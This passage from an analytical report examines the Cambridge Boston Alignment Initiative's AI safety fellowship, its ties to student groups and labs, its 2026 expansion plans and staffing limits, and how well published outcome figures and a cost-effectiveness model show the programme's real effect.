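For summer 2026, CBAI advertised "extensive collaboration" with five university groups: the Bau Lab at Northeastern, the Tegmark Lab, FutureTech and the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, and the Science of Natural and Artificial Intelligence Group at Harvard. Some earlier arrangements were more specific. In 2025, fellows in joint positions with FutureTech or Harvard's Berkman Klein Center could use offices at MIT or Harvard, respectively. In spring 2026, CBAI expected fellows with mentors in the Cambridge area to work in their mentor's lab at least one day a week.

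Unlike a weekly call, a day in the lab lets a fellow ask a doctoral student a quick question, hear about failed experiments and find out what the group is working on next. The link with FutureTech is the best documented, since both Simons and Verdun have worked there.

The spring fellows also shared workspace, speaker events and workshops with AISST and MAIA. Students deciding whether to apply can therefore meet current fellows, and fellows can meet students who might later join their projects.

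Fellows with distant mentors benefit less from the location. CBAI's 2026 mentors included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Fellows presumably met these mentors mostly online. They still had the office, the managers and each other, all of which CBAI could have provided in another city.

### Can CBAI grow this fast?

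For 2026, CBAI planned to quadruple its staff, double the size of its cohort and run three rounds a year instead of one. Spring and summer alone offered about 45 places, three times as many as in 2025. An autumn round of 15 to 30 would have brought the total to between 60 and 75, or four to five times the 2025 number. Over the whole year, the larger team would only roughly keep up with the number of fellows, although it could give each round more attention.

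CBAI can probably find enough mentors, since it has five university groups nearby and other mentors working remotely. In summer 2025, MATS had 98 participants and 57 mentors, or 1.7 participants per mentor (MATS, 2025). At that ratio, CBAI would need about 17 mentors for 30 fellows, compared with 9 for 15. Good mentors are harder to find because MATS and other programmes want many of the same people.

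Research managers look like the tighter constraint. For spring 2026 CBAI advertised for one technical and one governance manager. If these were the only two, each had seven or eight fellows. Assuming managers spent 70 per cent of a 40-hour week on fellows, they could give each fellow just under four hours a week. With 30 fellows, the same two managers could have given each less than two hours. CBAI therefore needed about two more managers by 8 June to keep the spring level of support.

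CBAI was advertising for managers to start in May, which left them a few weeks at most to settle in. Suitable people are also hard to find. CBAI wants managers with research experience who are willing to spend at least a year helping with other people's projects, and many good researchers would rather lead their own.

A spring fellow who took the full four-month extension would have finished on 10 August, the last day of the summer programme. If managers keep helping fellows during extensions, they have to look after two cohorts at once.

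CBAI was also still working out how to run a larger programme. *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*, another advert with a May start date, was for someone to develop CBAI's systems for matching fellows with mentors, tracking their progress and evaluating the programme. Summer applications had closed on 12 April, so the new employee would have started too late to have much influence on that cohort's selection. The job paid $100,000 to $125,000, and a second post, *Fellowship Operations Associate*, paid $70,000 to $90,000. Together with one full-time research manager, these posts would add $270,000 to $360,000 a year in salaries, between a quarter and a third of what CBAI spent in 2024.

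CBAI was also preparing a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity. Fellows would study subjects such as whether AI systems could help someone create a biological threat, and how to regulate research that could be used for harm as well as good. CBAI's *Research Manager, AIxBio (Part-time)* describes the manager's role as open to people who want to keep another job. The fellowship can use biosecurity experts as mentors, so it need not take many mentors away from the AI safety programme, but it gives a young organisation another programme to run.

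It is unclear how much of the plan CBAI carried out. There is no known public list of the summer 2026 fellows and no known call for applications to an autumn round, which should have been well under way by now. CBAI may have postponed or cancelled that round, or recruited for it without a public call. The lack of a call for 2027 is weaker evidence of a change of plan, because the deadline for spring 2026 was in mid-December and CBAI expected to extend it.

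## What participants went on to do, and what the figures show

### The first research fellows

CBAI has published results for one cohort of research fellows, from summer 2025. The results appear in three recruitment notices: its call for spring 2026, its advert for a research programme associate, and the summer 2026 call that Ogar reposted.

| Outcome | Spring call, December 2025 | Job advert, 2026 | Summer call, April 2026 |
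|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Goodfire and Constellation | Goodfire and Redwood Research | Goodfire and Redwood |
| Papers | Accepted at NeurIPS and ICLR | Spotlight paper at a NeurIPS workshop; papers at ICLR | Accepted at NeurIPS and ICLR |
| Policy | Presented reports to policymakers in Washington | Not mentioned | Shared reports with policymakers in Washington |
| New organisations | Fellows set up a research group | Not mentioned | Fellows set up a research group |
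| Extensions | About half of fellows, for one to four months | Not mentioned | No figure for 2025 |

None of the notices gives the number of fellows. CBAI advertised up to 15 places, so "about half" means seven or eight people at most. CBAI funds the extensions itself, so an extension shows that CBAI thought a project deserved more time, but it isn't an outside judgement of the work.

The employment claim could rest on as few as two people, one at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and one at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. Later notices name Redwood Research instead of Constellation, and CBAI does not explain why. A fellow may have moved from Constellation to Redwood, or CBAI may have corrected a mistake or picked a different example.

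Only one of the papers is easy to trace. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) tests whether researchers can recover a language model's reasoning from its internal activity when the model writes that reasoning in encoded text. According to a footnote, Ching Fang did the work as a CBAI fellow. CBAI gives no titles, authors or number for the ICLR papers, and does not identify the policy reports or the new research group.

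NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the main machine learning conferences, and papers in their main programmes have gone through a demanding review. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference. They usually take shorter, less finished work, and many let researchers submit the same work to a full conference later. BlackboxNLP (2025), another interpretability workshop, accepted 28 full papers and 26 abstracts that could be resubmitted in this way, or 55 per cent of its 99 submissions.

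A spotlight is still a distinction, because organisers give it to papers they think stand out. It is a good result for a project that began in June and had a paper accepted by September. The workshop was also large, and Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended. But two of CBAI's notices are less precise than the job advert. They describe fellows only as "accepted into NeurIPS", which many readers will take to mean the main conference.

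### What the student groups count

In a review of its members' work over summer 2024, AISST counted "over 24" technical papers and governance works released since 1 June. It did not say how many members it had, but *Strategic Planning*, an article in Harvard Magazine, put the group's size at about 60 students around that time.

The review describes about 25 works. Eleven, including a benchmark for software verification and a report on licensing advanced AI, involved a Harvard undergraduate or someone who had graduated that year. Two much more senior researchers, Samuel Marks and Claudio Mayrink Verdun, account for nine. Marks was already working at Anthropic, and Verdun was a Harvard postdoc. Three of Verdun's papers are about medical scanning, which few people would consider AI safety.

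AISST counts its members' work regardless of where they did it or who supervised it. This is a fair way to show that a club has productive members, but it is weak evidence of how much the club contributed. The review acknowledges that "many come to AISST equipped to contribute".

AISST provides less evidence about jobs. Its home page shows the logos of organisations where members have gone on to work full-time, with a note that a logo does not imply a current affiliation. An organisation's logo can appear because a single former member worked there, and it can stay up after that person leaves.

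MIT AI Alignment reports more than 300 active members, more than 1,300 people in its Slack workspace, and 43 papers by members and alumni. MIT's club directory lists the group with 127 members and three officers.

The two membership figures probably count different things. The directory most likely counts people who joined through MIT's own system, while MAIA accepts students from other universities. MAIA does not define "active", and 300 is a lot for a group whose board considers each membership application individually, so the figure may include people in its reading groups or regulars at its events. Both figures could be correct, but MAIA looks either twice or five times as large as AISST depending on which one is used.

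The count of 43 papers has a similar problem. It includes work by alumni, so it rises as former members publish, even if current students write nothing.

### Individual routes

Fang's route from the CBAI fellowship to a job is the best documented. Fang finished a doctorate at Columbia's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in September 2024 and then became a postdoc at Harvard. The CBAI fellowship began in June 2025. In September Fang moved to a three-month fellowship at Goodfire, which pairs each fellow with a senior researcher, and by November had a full-time research post there.

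Fang had a permanent job five months after starting at CBAI, which is fast. But Fang already had a doctorate, an internship at Apple and a talk at ICLR, and had been studying how neural networks work before joining. The job involves applying interpretability to scientific models, so whether it counts as AI safety depends on how broadly one defines the field.

Marks was a postdoc at Northeastern and a member of AISST, the Harvard group, and had joined Anthropic by summer 2024. A Sam Marks, presumably the same person, was on CBAI's board in its 2024 tax filing. In 2025 Marks wrote the workshop paper with Fang. A year later Marks and Rowan Wang, who had worked on two AISST-listed papers as a Harvard undergraduate, both contributed to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a project on Anthropic's alignment blog about training models to report what they have learned. Wang's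 part in the project does not establish that Wang had a job at Anthropic, but it suggests that a student group can be useful long after the reading group ends, by putting undergraduates in touch with people who later work at AI companies.

The founders have mostly stayed in the field too. Trevor Levin went to CBAI's main funder. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists Alexandra Bates at Constellation and Alexander Davies, apparently the founder known as Xander, at the UK AI Security Institute. All four founders cared enough about AI safety in 2022 to start an organisation, so their later careers are poor evidence of how its programmes affect participants.

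Gabriel Wu told Harvard Magazine about expecting to drift into an academic career until Naomi Bashkansky, another AISST member, argued that people with their abilities had a duty to do something about AI. Wu became the group's director and planned to work in AI safety. This account is better evidence of influence than a list of employers because it describes a change of plan and what prompted it. It is still one person's recollection, and the article ends before Wu's career began.

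People like these are easy to find because they succeeded and stayed. Neither AISST nor a student who left a reading group early for another career has any reason to publicise the connection. About 130 people enrolled in the introductory fellowship in autumn 2022. Neither group has published what happened to most of the others, so it is not possible to tell how typical Marks or Wu is.

### What fuller reporting looks like

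MATS, a large research fellowship based in Berkeley, publishes much more about its participants' outcomes. It says that 446 fellows have taken part in four years and written more than 150 papers, and that about 80 per cent of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. MATS says in another notice that the 80 per cent refers to people who graduated before 2025, so readers know roughly whom the figure covers and that it excludes people who finished too recently to have settled into work.

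*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) also gives the response rate for an earlier survey. Of the alumni from the first four programmes, 46 per cent replied (72 people), and 78 per cent of those who replied were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems. The response rate lets readers calculate a range for the true share, which nobody can do for CBAI. There were about 157 alumni, so the share was about 36 per cent if none of those who didn't reply worked in the field, and about 90 per cent if all of them did. The real figure is probably well inside that range.

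Detailed reporting also makes mistakes easier to find. In an analysis of a survey from the third quarter of 2025, MATS says that between 50 and more than 80 per cent of respondents work at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort, but its table implies about 95 per cent overall. The same table puts about 81 per cent at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, so many people must be counted in both categories. MATS warns that its most engaged alumni are the most likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

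ERA's reporting is closer to CBAI's. ERA says it has supported more than 200 fellows and names 27 of them, under 14 per cent, with their employers. It presents these as a selection, so readers can infer little about the rest. At least one entry is out of date, since the list gives Claire Dennis's employer as the Centre for the Governance of AI, while a profile on the same page says that Dennis now works at Microsoft.

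CBAI's results are too recent for it to match MATS, but it could already publish the number of fellows, what each was doing six months later, and how many did not reply. It may plan to do this, since the research programme associate's job includes evaluating the programme.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Even complete figures would show only what people did after a programme. CBAI's effect is the difference between that and what they would have done without it. This is hard to measure because the fellowship selects people with research ability and an interest in AI safety, many of whom would have entered the field anyway. The problem is worse for more competitive programmes. MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, and anyone who can win a place against that competition has other options.

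The best reply is that talented people still need a way in. A neuroscientist with Fang's record might have stayed in neuroscience, or moved into AI safety two years later. In MATS's 2024 survey of its alumni, 10 per cent thought the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent said one to six months. If they are right, the benefit is real, but much smaller than crediting the programme with every alumni paper would suggest.

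In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni cited better research skills as a benefit, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV or reference may only help one good candidate get a job that another would have taken.

CBAI sometimes turns down strong applicants only because no suitable mentor has room. It could follow these people and compare them with its fellows, which would be an unusually good test of its own effect. One cohort would be too small to settle much. If each group had 15 people, and 12 fellows and eight rejected applicants were working in AI safety, the difference could easily be due to chance. Combining several cohorts would start to be informative.

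Anyone who adds up the field's results also risks counting the same people and papers more than once. Carson Ezell has belonged to AISST, served as CBAI's treasurer and been a fellow at ERA. ERA's *Our Fellows* also lists an MIT student who co-led MAIA. Fang and Marks's paper could count for CBAI because of Fang and, by the method AISST used in 2024, for AISST because of Marks. Such overlap is common in the field. Of 647 alumni of nine other fellowships, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one more.

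More than one programme can deserve credit for the same person. If a student would never have applied to ERA without AISST, or got a job without ERA, both programmes made the difference. Each can truthfully claim that researcher, but a funder who adds up their totals will count one person twice. Programmes could avoid much of this double counting by publishing how many of their participants had already done another programme.

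The follow-up is also very short. CBAI was advertising its first cohort's achievements about four months after the fellowship ended. Measuring results this early probably understates publications. In the 2025 MATS survey, 79 per cent of respondents from the 4.0 to 6.1 cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 36 per cent from the two most recent cohorts. Early figures can also overstate careers in AI safety, because someone who takes a first job in the field may leave after a year. They have some value, since a lack of any papers or jobs would be a bad sign, but they can't show whether people stay.

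### An attempt to put a number on it

In July 2023, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimated the counterfactual effect directly. The model came out of work for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. It covers a hypothetical student group with a budget of $350,000, a composite of groups at top universities like Harvard and MIT.

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to trick). Work counts for less if it is done by more junior people, on less relevant topics or further in the future.

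In the post's simplified example of the method, ten undergraduates take part in a programme that costs $200,000. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. The programme leads them to work on a relevant topic instead of an irrelevant one. Each student is therefore worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, the programme produces 11.6, and $1 million would buy 58 QARYs.

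The full version replaces these figures with estimates of how many participants reach each kind of job, how able they are, what they work on and when. In this version, a professor counts as ten research scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of one. Research loses 20 per cent of its value for each year of delay, so work done ten years from now is worth about a tenth as much as work done today. The resulting estimate for the student group is 50 QARYs, or about 140 per $1 million.

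| Use of the money | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 340 |
| One year of an exceptional scientist | 170 |
| Student group | 140 |
| Five years of an exceptional PhD student | 35 |
| Online machine-learning safety course for undergraduates | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | 4.7 |

Student groups look good in the model partly because they attract PhD students, who can soon do useful research. The comparison with the scientist is also more impressive than it seems, because the model assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as average and the topic ten times as relevant.

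The model can't be used to test whether AISST or MAIA changes careers, because the size of that change is one of its inputs. If a group redirected half as many people as the model assumes, its result would fall to roughly 70. The post calls most of its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and says that reasonable disagreement about which research topics matter could change the final answer a thousandfold. The student group ranks first among the four student programmes with a very high discount rate and ties for last with a very low one.

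Readers raised other problems. One asked which inputs came from surveys or other evidence and which from the Center for AI Safety's own views. The scientist comparison depends on a tenfold difference in ability, which another reader could not find in the published code. The model also leaves out governance work, so it would give AISST's policy fellowship no value. It values irrelevant research at zero, so someone who learns machine learning at a bootcamp and goes on to make AI more powerful counts as zero, even though the programme may have done harm by training them.

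The model is most useful as a list of what to measure. A student group could find out how many of its members start a research career and ask them what they had planned before joining. Answers from even one year's intake could replace the model's most important guesses.

### CBAI's place in the talent pipeline

CBAI and the groups it sponsors cover the early and middle steps. The reading groups introduce the subject, CAMBRIA teaches the programming, and the research fellowship offers a first serious project. CBAI's donation page also lists "building careers" as part of its work, but CBAI mostly relies on others for the last steps. Universities train the PhD students, and AI companies, institutes and nonprofits provide the jobs. Larger fellowships such as MATS, whose first phase lasts 12 weeks, overlap with CBAI's fellowship and can also follow it.

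Few people seem to take these steps in order. Fang and Verdun already had doctorates when they arrived, and some AISST undergraduates were publishing without having done a CBAI research fellowship. Among the 647 alumni of other fellowships, only 12.4 per cent had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1 per cent did one afterwards. Those figures exclude reading groups, where many may have started, but most people seem to need only one research fellowship or stop after one. CBAI's fellowship may therefore compete with MATS and ERA for applicants at least as often as it prepares people for those programmes.

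The usual next step for CBAI's participants is unknown. Documented destinations for the research fellows include Goodfire and Redwood Research. Those for AISST members include a doctorate at Stanford, an internship at METR (a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do), and work at Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of these people joined organisations that already employed many AI safety researchers, and several moved to California to do so, although CBAI's founders had hoped to build up the field around Boston.
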